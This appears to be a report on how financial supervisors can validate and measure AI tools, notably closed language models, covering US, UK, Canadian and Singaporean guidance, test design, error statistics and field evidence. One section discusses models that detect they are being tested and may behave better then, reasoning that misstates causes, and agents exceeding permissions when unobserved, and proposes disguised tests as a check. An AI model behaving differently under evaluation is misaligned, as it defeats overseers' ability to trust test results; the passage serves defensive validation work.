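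SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This includes a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that this definition is narrower than the 2011 one.

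Under the guidance, how much a bank checks a model depends on how much harm the model could do. A model's inherent risk grows with its complexity, the number of assumptions behind it and any weakness in its data. Its materiality depends on how much the bank's decisions rely on it and on the purpose of those decisions. For a supervisor, a tool that ranks every bank in the country is therefore more material than one that drafts meeting invitations, even if both run on the same language model. The agencies also ask banks to consider risk across models, because several may share data or assumptions. If a supervisor has three tools built on one vendor's model, all three could change on the same day.

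The agencies define model risk by its adverse financial consequences, which doesn't suit a supervisor. When a supervisor wrongly clears a broker, the broker's customers may lose a great deal of money, but the supervisor loses none. A supervisor that uses the guidance has to count harm to customers, to wrongly accused firms and to its own court cases.

The agencies call critical review by objective experts "effective challenge". Reviewers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get the model changed. A reviewer can easily have two of these without the third. The innovation team that bought a tool understands it but wants it to succeed. A visiting academic may be expert and independent but have no say over whether the tool goes live. A small authority could ask a specialist from another authority to review the tool, and give that person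 a written right to report to the board before launch.

Validation under SR 26-2 has three parts, and a closed language model affects each of them differently.

| Part | What a validator normally does | What changes with a closed language model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Assesses the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developer's own tests | The vendor withholds much of this; the validator can still examine the search step, the instructions to the model and the alert thresholds |
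| Outcomes analysis | Compares the model's outputs with what really happened | Little, if the authority has past cases with known outcomes |
| Ongoing monitoring | Checks that the model still works as products, clients and markets change | The vendor may change the model too |

The agencies acknowledge that buyers may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but say the same principles still apply. They expect a bank to learn what it can about the product's design, development data and performance, have internal or external reviewers validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with outcomes. If the bank customises the product, it should document and justify the changes. The agencies also accept that comparing a model with other models can be more practical than studying its theory.

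Validators of a closed language model therefore have to rely mainly on outcomes analysis. This is a serious limitation, because testing shows only how a model performs on cases like those in the test, while understanding why it works lets a validator predict where it will fail. A tool that reads complaints about pensions well may read complaints about crypto-assets poorly, and validators won't know until they test it on those too.

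### What the US guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 is addressed to banks and does not cover the supervisors' own tools. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks whose exposure to model risk is significant because they use many or complex models or do business outside traditional community banking.

The revised interagency guidance on model risk management sets no enforceable standard. The agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The law firm Davis Polk says they deliberately made the guidance unenforceable, because examiners had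 long treated the 2011 version as if it were law.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, so it applies to a classical machine-learning model that a bank uses to detect money laundering, but not to a large language model that analyses the same transactions. The footnote leaves the controls for excluded tools to each bank's own risk management. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to address the risks of these tools. That is right in principle, but the footnote doesn't explain what adequate validation looks like.

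The agencies promised to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request for information as planned, and the agencies did not appear to have published it by early December. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for a review of whether the existing guidance is "fit for the future", according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms* (Randall, 2026) reported that in July she also asked for lighter requirements for smaller institutions.

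By June, examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group of US state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of the country's banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That month, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). By October, banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers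 and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, issued the most substantial federal document, a framework for its examiners to assess banks' use of "super intelligence". It announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC applies the term to the technologies that US law had called AI, not to machines that outperform people. President Trump signed an order in September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains.

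The OCC (2026) bases its sixteen-component framework mainly on the idea that controls should increase with the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. The OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC finds some principles of model risk management instructive for validation. A bank may have to adapt the frequency, scope and independence of its checks because a system's answers vary from run to run and vendors update their models continuously. The framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks.

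The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it. The agency also expects AI tools to make bank supervision more efficient. The framework gives examiners sixteen components to consider when they look at a bank's AI, but it does not cover the AI they may use themselves.

### British, Canadian and Singaporean standards

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its own principles, SS1/23, since May 2024. They cover banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. The PRA's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it suits language models better than the US definition does. Under the principles, banks should make sure that a vendor's model has been validated to the same standard as their own. This is hard for an outsider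 to establish when the vendor is a frontier AI company.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Unlike SR 26-2, it does not exclude generative AI. Under E-23, institutions remain responsible for the models they buy.

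The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has dealt most directly with generative AI. In a December 2024 paper on how banks manage AI model risk, it described "compensatory testing", extra tests that the buyer runs to make up for what a supplier won't disclose. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents, and consulted on them until the end of January 2026.

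An authority that wants a ready-made standard for its own language-model tools would do best to combine the US, British and Singaporean approaches. The US letter explains validation most clearly, the British definition is wide enough to cover such tools, and the Singaporean idea of compensatory testing suits a model that nobody outside the vendor can inspect.

### Rules for supervisors' own models

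US federal agencies must follow M-25-21, a memorandum on their use of AI that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to important services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must also monitor the system, train the staff who use it, keep human oversight and give people a way to appeal. If the agency can't see the code or the data, the memorandum directs it to test the system in other ways, such as by sending it questions and observing the answers.

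The memorandum's definition of an agency includes independent regulators, and both the Federal Reserve Board and the SEC have published compliance plans. The OCC is part of the Treasury and is covered by the Treasury's plan. But much of US supervision falls outside the memorandum. FINRA and the NFA are industry bodies, state banking departments answer to their states, and the regional Reserve Banks, which employ most of the Federal Reserve's examiners, are separate from the Board.

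Even a covered agency may decide that its supervisory tools are not high-impact. It can plausibly argue that no significant decision depends on a tool that ranks firms for examination, because a ranking is not a fine or the loss of a licence. But errors in a ranking are among the hardest to notice. A supervisor that follows only the minimum rules could therefore leave its riskiest tool without independent testing.

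The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed financial regulators' use of AI in *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services* (2025). The regulators told the GAO that they combine AI outputs with other information and do not base decisions on AI alone. This is reassuring about how staff use the tools, but it is the regulators' own account and includes no error rates.

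The Federal Reserve's stress tests are a better precedent. Each year the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession, and the results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. Staff who did not build the models validate them, and since 2012 a council of outside academics has advised on the process. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the Federal Reserve managed the risk of individual models well but had not applied the same principles to the whole system of models, whose errors can combine. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board proposed publishing its models in detail and inviting comment on them.

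A supervisor can hold its own models to roughly the standard it expects of banks. This is easier for the Federal Reserve's stress-test models than for a vendor's AI tool, because the Federal Reserve wrote them and its validators can read all the code. Banks also challenge stress-test results they think are wrong, since they have money at stake and their own models to compare. But a firm won't complain if an AI tool fails to select it for an examination. A supervisor using a vendor's model can inspect less of it and has fewer outsiders checking its work, so its own testing has to be better.

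### Validating a closed language model

Suppose a conduct supervisor wants to use a tool that reads brokers' complaint files and flags those that suggest mis-selling (the sale of unsuitable products). An integrator built the tool on a frontier AI vendor's model.

**Inventory.** The supervisor first lists every AI tool its staff use, with a separate entry for each use. The entry for the complaints tool records its owner, the vendor, the exact model version, the instructions given to the model, the data it reads, the decisions that rely on it and the date of its last validation. The list should include chatbots that staff have started using on their own, because nobody has tested those uses. When a vendor announces a new version, the supervisor can search the list for the tools it has to retest.

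**Intended use.** The owner writes down what the tool is for and what it is not for. Here, it flags English-language complaints about retail investments for an investigator to read, and it may not close a file. The same document should state who may start the system, what data it may reach, and when a person must step in or suspend it, which are among the items Morrison Foerster lists from the OCC's framework. The owner should also set the pass mark at this point. If she waits for the results, she will be tempted to accept 78% because that is what the tool scored.

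Validators build a private test set from past files whose outcomes the authority already knows, including both proven mis-selling and ordinary complaints that led to no finding of wrongdoing. Old case records contain mistakes, so two experienced investigators should reread each file separately and settle their disagreements before anyone runs the tool.

Published enforcement decisions make poor test cases because the developer may have trained the model on them, in which case it can recall the answer without working it out from the file. Unpublished cases and cases from after the model's training data ends are safer. Changing the names and amounts in published cases helps a little, but a famous scandal is still recognisable.

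A second problem arises if the integrator adjusts the instructions until the tool does well on the test files, because the score then shows only that the instructions suit those files. The supervisor can give the integrator one set of files to work with and keep another sealed for validation. The supervisor must send the sealed files to the model to use them, so the ban on training and the limits on storage must also cover test data.

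**Error categories.** A single accuracy figure hides the differences between errors that matter most to a supervisor, so validators should count each kind separately.

| Error | Example in the complaints tool | Why it needs its own count |
|---|---|---|
| Missed case | It does not flag a broker who sold high-risk bonds to a retired couple | Nobody reads the file again |
| False alarm | It flags a complaint about a late statement | It uses up investigators' time |
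| Invented fact | It quotes a phone call that is not in the file | The quote may end up in a finding |
| Wrong source | It gives a true fact but links to another page | Staff waste time or stop checking links |
| Omission | It leaves out a signed risk warning | The summary is unfair to the broker |
| No usable answer | It refuses, or stops halfway through a long file | Staff may take silence for a clean result |

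Validators need large samples to detect rare errors. If they check 100 summaries and find no invented quotes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After *n* checks without an error, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so validators need about 300 such checks to rule out an error rate above 1% at that confidence level.

The tool's answers also vary between runs on the same file. Validators should run each file several times and record how often the result changes. If the tool flags a file on one run but not the next, an investigator can't defend either result to a broker's lawyer.

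To judge a tool that finds 85% of mis-selling cases, the supervisor needs to know how many its own staff would find. Investigators who have never seen the files should read a random sample of them in the time they would normally have, without knowing the tool's results. If they find 70% of the cases, the tool is an improvement, but if they find 95%, it is worth using only on files that nobody would otherwise read.

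Supervisors can also compare the model's verdicts with those of a second model, preferably from another developer. This is mainly useful for finding files that a person should review, since at least one model is wrong whenever the verdicts differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models from different companies can share errors.

Many vendors let a client pin a model to a dated version instead of always using the newest. The validation results then stay relevant until the vendor retires that version. The rest of the tool needs pinning too, because the integrator can change the answers by editing the instructions or replacing the search software, even if the model stays the same. Storing the version of every component with each output helps the supervisor later work out which files a faulty version handled.

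Vendors and integrators sometimes change a tool without notice. A supervisor can watch for such changes by running the same 50 files through the tool every week and comparing the verdicts with those from earlier weeks. If the number of changed verdicts suddenly rises, the supervisor should ask the vendor and the integrator what they have altered.

### Retesting after an update

Vendors present a new version as an improvement, and on average it often is, but it can still be worse at one supervisor's task. For example, if the old version of the complaints tool finds 340 of 400 known cases of mis-selling and the new one finds 320, its sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) drops from 85% to 80%. The supervisor then needs to determine whether the drop reflects a real decline or chance.

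The answer depends on which cases each version found.

| | New version finds it | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds it** | 305 | 35 | 340 |
| **Old version misses it** | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| **Total** | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The versions give the same result on 350 cases, which therefore can't show which version is better. They differ on 50. The update lost 35 cases that the old version found and gained 15 that it missed. If the two versions were equally good, each of those 50 cases would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test uses this idea. It asks how often 50 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 35 to 15, in either direction:

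p = 2 × [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,15)] ÷ 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.007

C(50,*k*) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* heads in 50 tosses. Two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven only about seven times in a thousand, so the decline is very probably real. Its size is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 8.4 percentage points.

An analyst who sees only the two totals might compare 340 out of 400 with 320 out of 400 as if they came from different sets of cases. That calculation gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the analyst might approve the update. The method is wrong here because it allows for the possibility that the new version got harder cases, when both versions got the same ones. A supervisor should therefore keep the result for each case, and ask vendors and integrators for case-by-case results too.

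Small authorities will struggle to detect a decline like this. With 40 known cases, a drop from 34 to 32 might consist of four losses and two gains, and the same test would then give a p-value of about 0.69. An authority with so few cases could pool test results with other authorities, or at least have an investigator read every lost case.

Reading the lost cases is worthwhile even with a large test set. If 30 of the 35 are scanned documents, the fault may lie in the software that turns scans into text, and the integrator can perhaps fix it in a day. If they are all complaints from elderly customers, the supervisor has a bigger problem than a five-point drop suggests. Running the old version twice also helps. If it loses about a dozen cases and gains about a dozen between the two runs, a good part of the difference between versions is ordinary variation.

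Known cases of mis-selling can't be used to measure false alarms, so the supervisor also needs to compare the two versions on files with no misconduct. It might accept 20 more missed cases if the update removed thousands of useless flags. It might also run both versions for as long as the vendor supports the old one. Together they find 355 of the 400 cases, more than either does alone, but they will also raise more false alarms. These comparisons don't show how well the tool will detect misconduct that no one has ever caught, so the supervisor also needs evidence from the field.

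### Models that guess

Language models often make up a fact they can't find in a file, where a good investigator would write that it isn't there. Some models do this far more than others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly.

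Many models exceed 50% on this measure. It covers only the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of all answers are false. In an invented example, two models are each asked 1,000 questions. The first answers 700 correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the other 300, giving 180 false answers. The second answers 600 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 400, giving 16 false answers. The first model ranks higher by correct answers but gives about eleven times as many false ones, so most supervisors would be better off using the second for an examination file.

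Whether a tool should answer a question or decline depends on how harmful a false answer would be. An authority can score a correct answer as +1, a declined answer as 0 and a false answer as −*k*. If the tool has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). An authority that considers a false answer four times as bad as a correct one is good should want a tool that answers only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. It can use the same scoring to compare suppliers.

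AA-Omniscience tests what a model remembers, while a supervisory tool usually gives the model documents to read. The published rates are therefore a reason to test for guessing, but they don't predict how often the authority's tool will guess. Validators can measure this directly by asking questions that the documents don't answer. They might take a year of board minutes, remove the meeting at which directors approved the liquidity policy, give the tool the rest, and ask for the date of approval. The correct answer is that the minutes don't give one. A few hundred such questions will show how often the tool makes up an answer, and whether telling it that "not stated" is acceptable changes that rate.

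### Models that recognise a test

Validation relies on a model behaving in use as it did in testing. This is less safe to assume with recent models, which sometimes detect signs of a test and write in their reasoning that they may be in one. A model that detects a test could behave better during it than in ordinary work.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out or misstate what produced its answer. It is therefore poor evidence of why the model flagged a firm, which matters to any supervisor that plans to keep it as proof. An investigator may still find it useful as a list of points to check.

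A model's ability to notice that it is being tested should probably not worry an authority much if it only wants complaints summarised. A test for dangerous behaviour, such as an attempt to escape from a closed computing environment, looks very different from a routine file about an unsuitable bond, and a model that notices a test does not necessarily behave differently. The concern is greater for agents that can search systems, open records and send messages, because a supervisor has to know how an agent will act when it has a chance to exceed its permissions and nobody seems to be watching.

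Supervisors can at least make their tests look like ordinary work. Validators should send test files through the same accounts and in the same format as live ones, without names such as "test_case_14" or unusually tidy contents. They can also mix known cases into the live queue. Someone outside the investigating team then has to keep a list of the planted files and remove them before anyone contacts a broker about a complaint it has already settled.

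To check whether the model behaves differently when tested, validators can run the same 400 cases twice, once labelled as a test and once disguised as live work, and compare the results using McNemar's test again. If the tool finds clearly more cases when the label is present, the supervisor should rely on the disguised result. Equal results are only mildly reassuring, because a model that detects the disguise would behave the same way both times.

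## Measuring whether the tool finds more misconduct

A tool can pass every test on old files and still add little to what a supervisor catches. Half of the test files may contain misconduct, while perhaps one firm in a hundred in the market is seriously at fault. Staff also have time to examine only some of the firms the tool flags. The supervisor therefore also has to measure how many guilty firms its examinations find with the tool and how many they would have found without it.

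### Why most flags can be wrong

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of guilty firms that a tool flags. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent firms that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged firms that are guilty. "Guilty" here means seriously at fault, whether or not anyone has proved it.

A hypothetical supervisor oversees 42,000 firms, 1% of which are guilty of misconduct. Its tool flags 80% of the guilty firms and 5% of the innocent ones.

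| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guilty** | 336 | 84 | 420 |
| **Innocent** | 2,079 | 39,501 | 41,580 |
| **Total** | 2,415 | 39,585 | 42,000 |

The precision is 336 ÷ 2,415, or about 14%, so roughly six flags in seven point at innocent firms. Innocent firms outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1, and a small share of a very large group is still a lot of firms. If *b* is the share of firms that are guilty, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false alarm rate, then

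precision = *sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If 10% of the firms were guilty, 64% of the same tool's flags would be correct. With 1% guilty, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for half of the flags to be correct. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here. With 1% guilty, the tool classifies 95% of firms correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would classify 99% correctly.

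Models that predict accounting fraud do worse than this, because fewer than one firm in a hundred commits fraud that leads to enforcement. The Kelley School of Business at Indiana University gives an example with 10,000 listed companies, about 60 of them fraudulent. Newer models catch 42 of the 60 but wrongly flag 3,976 honest companies, a precision of about 1%. Beneish and Vorst (2022), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, compared seven such models and found that even the best produce more than 100 false flags for every true one. Beneish designed one of the seven, the M-Score of the late 1990s, and the comparison favours it, but his involvement doesn't change the arithmetic on false flags.

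Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what each error costs and who bears that cost, so Beneish and Vorst estimated the costs separately for auditors, investors and regulators. An auditor has to investigate each flag thoroughly or risk a lawsuit, but a supervisor can start with a cheap check, such as a request for one document. If catching a guilty firm is worth 20 times the cost of a check, checking flags is worthwhile as long as precision is above 5%.

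A sensitivity figure means little by itself, since a tool that flags every firm has a sensitivity of 100%. In CoBS Insights' *Predicting fraud before it happens* (2026), the developers of a model trained on US listed companies report that since 2006 it has correctly identified around 88% of the firms that went on to commit fraud, often up to four years ahead. A supervisor would also need to know how many honest firms it flagged. In another trial, the FCA and the Edinburgh company Malted AI built a small language model to classify records. Malted AI's chief executive reported "zero missed high risk classifications", according to Greenberg's *FCA and Malted AI Small Language Model Experiment “Extremely Encouraging”*. Here a supervisor would need to know how many other records the model wrongly classified as high risk, and how many high-risk records there were. If there were only 30, a model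 that misses one in ten could still have caught them all by luck.

### Choosing which firms to examine

Suppose the supervisor in the example has staff for 500 examinations. If it draws 500 firms at random from the 2,415 flags, it finds about 70 guilty ones. It also receives tips from customers and employees, 20% of which are right, so examining 500 tipped firms would find 100. If the supervisor replaced tips with the tool, it would catch fewer guilty firms, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool is 14 times better than picking firms at random.

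| How staff choose 500 firms | Guilty firms found |
|---|---|
| At random from all 42,000 | 5 |
| At random from the flags | 70 |
| From tips | 100 |
| Tipped firms that the tool also flags, then other flags | 124 |
| The 500 firms with the highest scores | 168 |

The last row assumes that the tool gives each firm a score and that guilty firms cluster near the top. Most tools do produce a score, and they flag firms whose score passes a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the sensitivity and the false alarm rate. If the stricter setting catches 40% of guilty firms and 0.8% of innocent ones, it flags 168 guilty and 333 innocent firms, which is about as many as staff can examine. The tool now misses more guilty firms, but the authority finds more than twice as many as it did by picking flagged firms at random. If the scores within the original flagged group did not separate guilty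 firms from innocent ones, ranking would not help and the total would stay at 70. A buyer should therefore ask for the precision among the top 500 firms, or however many its staff can examine.

Tips and flags work better together than either does alone. Of the 500 tipped firms, 100 are guilty, and the tool flags 80 of them. It also flags 20 of the 400 innocent ones. Staff first examine the 100 firms with both a tip and a flag, and four in five are guilty. They spend the other 400 examinations on flagged firms without a tip, where about 11% are guilty, and find another 44. The odds that a tipped firm is guilty are 1 to 4. The tool flags 80% of guilty firms and 5% of innocent ones, so a flag multiplies those odds by 16, to 4 to 1.

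That multiplication is valid only if the tool and the people who send tips make their mistakes independently. If the tool uses the same customer complaints that count as tips, it will often repeat the customers' errors, and a flag on a firm that already has a tip adds much less evidence. Tips also rarely reveal misconduct that the victims haven't noticed, so an authority should keep some examinations for firms that nobody has complained about.

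### Why nobody knows the true number of cases

A real supervisor would not know that 420 of its firms are guilty. Its staff can work out the tool's precision by examining the flagged firms and learning which flags were right. To work out the sensitivity, they would also have to know about the 84 guilty firms that the tool missed, which nobody examines. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* estimates that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. The study based this estimate on the 2002 collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which brought new scrutiny to its former clients.

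Developers lack a complete record of misconduct, so they use past enforcement as a substitute. In accounting research, this is usually a set of releases in which the SEC announces action over false accounts. A model trained on these releases learns to identify what the SEC pursued, which overlaps only partly with what companies did wrong. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, points out that it isn't clear whether even Enron was the subject of such a release, perhaps because it went bankrupt so soon after its fraud was exposed. The model he discusses covers frauds only up to 2008, because its developers judged that regulators cut back enforcement from about 2009 and left many later cases undetected.

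A supervisor's own records have the same defect, and a tool can reinforce it. If most of the proven cases involve small brokers, the tool will rate small brokers as high-risk, and examiners will return to them. They will find more cases there, which will make the tool appear to be right.

The model that Gow discusses, published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2020, also shows how easily a test can go wrong. In the 1% of companies it ranked highest, the machine-learning model found 16 frauds from 2003 to 2008, against nine for an older statistical model. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, reran the analysis and found some of the same fraudulent firms in both the training and test data. Many frauds last for years, so a model trained on a company's false accounts for 2002 can identify the same company in 2005 without having learned anything general about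 fraud.

The developers at first disputed that this mattered (Bao, Ke and colleagues, *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"*). In 2022 they published a correction acknowledging an error that had overstated performance. The corrected count was ten frauds against eight, while Walker counted eight for each model. The developers pointed out that their model still led if the test covered only 2003 to 2005. Gow objected that the original article had clearly used 2003 to 2008, and that a test period chosen after the results are known proves little. The journal closed its inquiry without establishing misconduct, but Klein (2023) argues in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* that the inquiry never examined how the error arose.

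The chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest company barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.3%, but the advantage at the top of the list, where examiners would have been working, mostly disappeared. A supervisor that tests a tool should keep all the years of one firm's misconduct together in either the training data or the test data, and train only on outcomes that staff knew at the time the tool would have made its prediction.

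Trends over time are just as hard to interpret. If confirmed cases fall from 100 to 60 a year after a tool goes live, firms may be behaving better because they expect to be caught. Or the tool may be missing misconduct that staff used to find, perhaps because firms have learned to avoid its triggers. To tell these apart, the authority needs measures that don't depend on the tool, such as customer losses and the results of random examinations. If these improve, deterrence is the likelier explanation. If they stay the same while the tool finds less, the tool is probably missing more misconduct.

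### How to find out what the tool misses

**Random examinations.** An authority can reserve some examinations for firms chosen at random, including firms the tool did not flag. Only this method can reveal kinds of misconduct nobody has thought of, and it also provides better training data for the next tool. It is expensive because misconduct is rare. Suppose the supervisor in the example knows that about 336 of the firms it flagged are guilty, then examines 200 unflagged firms and finds nothing. The share of guilty firms in the unflagged group could still be 1.5%, or nearly 600 firms, so the tool's sensitivity could be as low as 36%. With 1,000 random examinations, the supervisor would expect to find about two guilty firms, which would put the sensitivity between 54% and 97%.

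Few authorities can afford 1,000 examinations that mostly find nothing. They can get more from a limited budget by doing a short check on each firm, combining results over several years, and sampling more of the firms that scored just below the threshold. Uneven sampling is fine as long as staff record each firm's chance of selection. A firm with a 1-in-50 chance then counts as 50 firms in the estimate, and one with a 1-in-400 chance counts as 400.

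**Planted cases.** Validators can also measure sensitivity with the known cases they mix into the live queue, and can write new ones for kinds of misconduct with few past cases. If the tool finds 40 of 50 planted cases, its sensitivity for cases of that kind is probably between 66% and 90%. TLT's *FCA synthetic data and anti-money laundering project report* describes the laundering schemes planted in the FCA's synthetic data. Planted cases test only for schemes their writers could imagine, and a writer who knows how the tool works may unconsciously write cases that suit it. It is better for someone who has never seen the tool to write them.

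An authority can test whether the tool finds more misconduct by staggering its rollout. If it has twelve examination teams and wants them all to use the tool eventually, it can draw lots for the order and let three more teams start every quarter. The teams still waiting serve as the comparison group. Because all the teams work through the same market conditions, a financial crisis or a wave of complaints won't distort the result. The outcome to compare is the number of serious breaches confirmed per 100 examinations. The number of alerts is no use for this, since anyone can increase it by lowering a threshold. The people who judge whether a breach was serious shouldn't know which teams had the tool.

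Even with a good design, an authority needs about 290 examinations with the tool and 290 without it to reliably detect a rise in the hit rate from 20% to 30%, and more if the teams differ a lot in skill. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take thousands of examinations. Examiners should also follow the same procedure at every firm. If they look harder at a firm because the tool flagged it, they will find more there whether or not the flag was right.

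### Field evidence from Brazil

The strongest field study of a suptech tool comes from the Central Bank of Brazil. Since the end of 2010, the bank has used an application that continuously checks the reports of banks and other lenders. It compares each institution with its own past and its peers, and looks for internal inconsistencies, such as branch deposits that don't add up to the parent bank's total. When an alert appears, analysts write up the concern and pass it to supervisors, who may email or visit the institution.

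Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, studied 1,285 institutions that lend to companies. Between 2010 and 2022, supervisors contacted 204 of them at least once because of an alert. The study estimates

*y*(*b*,*t*) = *β* × Post(*b*,*t*) + *δ* × *X*(*b*,*t*−1) + *α*(*b*) + *α*(*t*) + *ε*(*b*,*t*)

where *y* is an outcome for bank *b* in month *t*, such as its bad loans as a share of its assets. Post equals one in the 24 months after supervisors first contacted the bank and zero otherwise. *X* holds characteristics such as size and capital. *α*(*b*) removes permanent differences between banks, *α*(*t*) removes whatever affected all banks in the same month, and *ε* is the remaining error. The coefficient *β* therefore shows how much contacted banks changed compared with banks that supervisors had not contacted, or not yet.

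After the contact, banks reported about 20% more bad loans and set aside more money to cover them. They also downgraded their riskiest borrowers, which brought their ratings closer to those that other banks already gave the same companies. This closer match suggests the banks had been under-reporting bad loans they already held. Contacted banks also cut credit to borrowers in arrears by 5% relative to sounder ones.

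Supervisors did not choose the 204 institutions at random. These institutions were larger and less profitable than the rest, and had thinner capital buffers. Degryse and colleagues checked that the two groups had moved in parallel before the contact and that the results held in a comparison with similar banks, so a different cause is less likely but still possible. They also found that uncontacted banks in the same municipality improved their risk reporting. This is good evidence of deterrence, but it means the contact also affected part of the comparison group, so the 20% estimate may be too low.

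The study measures what happens after supervisors act on an alert, but not how many troubled banks the application missed, how many alerts were groundless, or whether supervisors would have contacted the same banks anyway. A phone call prompted by an examiner's hunch might have had the same effect. The effects were stronger when more experienced supervisors handled the case, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the supervisors.

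The Brazilian application predates today's language models by more than a decade and works on structured returns. A bank would probably react much the same way to a well-founded concern raised by a frontier vendor's model, as long as an experienced supervisor presented it, but the study can't show whether such a model would pick the right banks.

### Simulated money laundering

Researchers can count every case a tool misses if they test it on synthetic data, because they know which cases are illicit. In Project Hertha, the London centre of the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England built a synthetic payment system with 1.8 million bank accounts, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of the accounts were illicit. They tested whether the operator of a payment system, which sees transfers between banks but knows little about the customers, could help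 banks that know their own customers but can't see the rest of the network.

*Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, from the BIS Innovation Hub, reports that simulated banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, and the payment system alone found 39%. When the banks added the payment system's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. For scheme types missing from the training data, adding the scores raised the share found from 33% to 41%. Each model flagged 1% of accounts, about as many as were illicit, so the share of flags that were correct roughly equaled the share of illicit accounts found. For the banks working alone, a little over half of the flags were wrong.

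Tightening the threshold reduced the share of flags that were wrong, as the 42,000-firm example would predict. Of the 500 accounts that the payment system's model ranked highest, only 5% were innocent. At a much looser threshold, the model found 51% of the illicit accounts, but 73% of its flags were wrong. The project calls the 73% a "false positive rate", a term that many statisticians reserve for the share of innocent accounts that are flagged. By that definition, the rate would be between 1% and 2%. A vendor could honestly quote either figure, so a buyer has to ask what it is a percentage of.

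The tools also depended heavily on past cases. A model trained on labelled examples found 39% of illicit accounts, while one that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6%, and more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong because most unusual behaviour is innocent. The labelled model did worse on types of scheme it had never seen, where it found 31%, compared with 48% for familiar ones. Supervisors can copy this test by removing one kind of misconduct from the training data and checking whether the tool still finds it.

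Hertha's percentages are weak evidence of how well the tool would catch real criminals, because its designers drew the laundering schemes from published reports and expert advice. The dataset has no business accounts, and its labels are all correct, whereas a real bank often never learns whether a suspicious customer was a launderer. The benchmark, in which banks worked alone, was also simulated. Project Aurora, the Hub's earlier work on laundering networks across institutions and borders, used synthetic data too. It entered a new phase in March 2024 to develop proofs of concept closer to real conditions, according to National Technology News' *Bank of England uses AI to spot payment fraud*.

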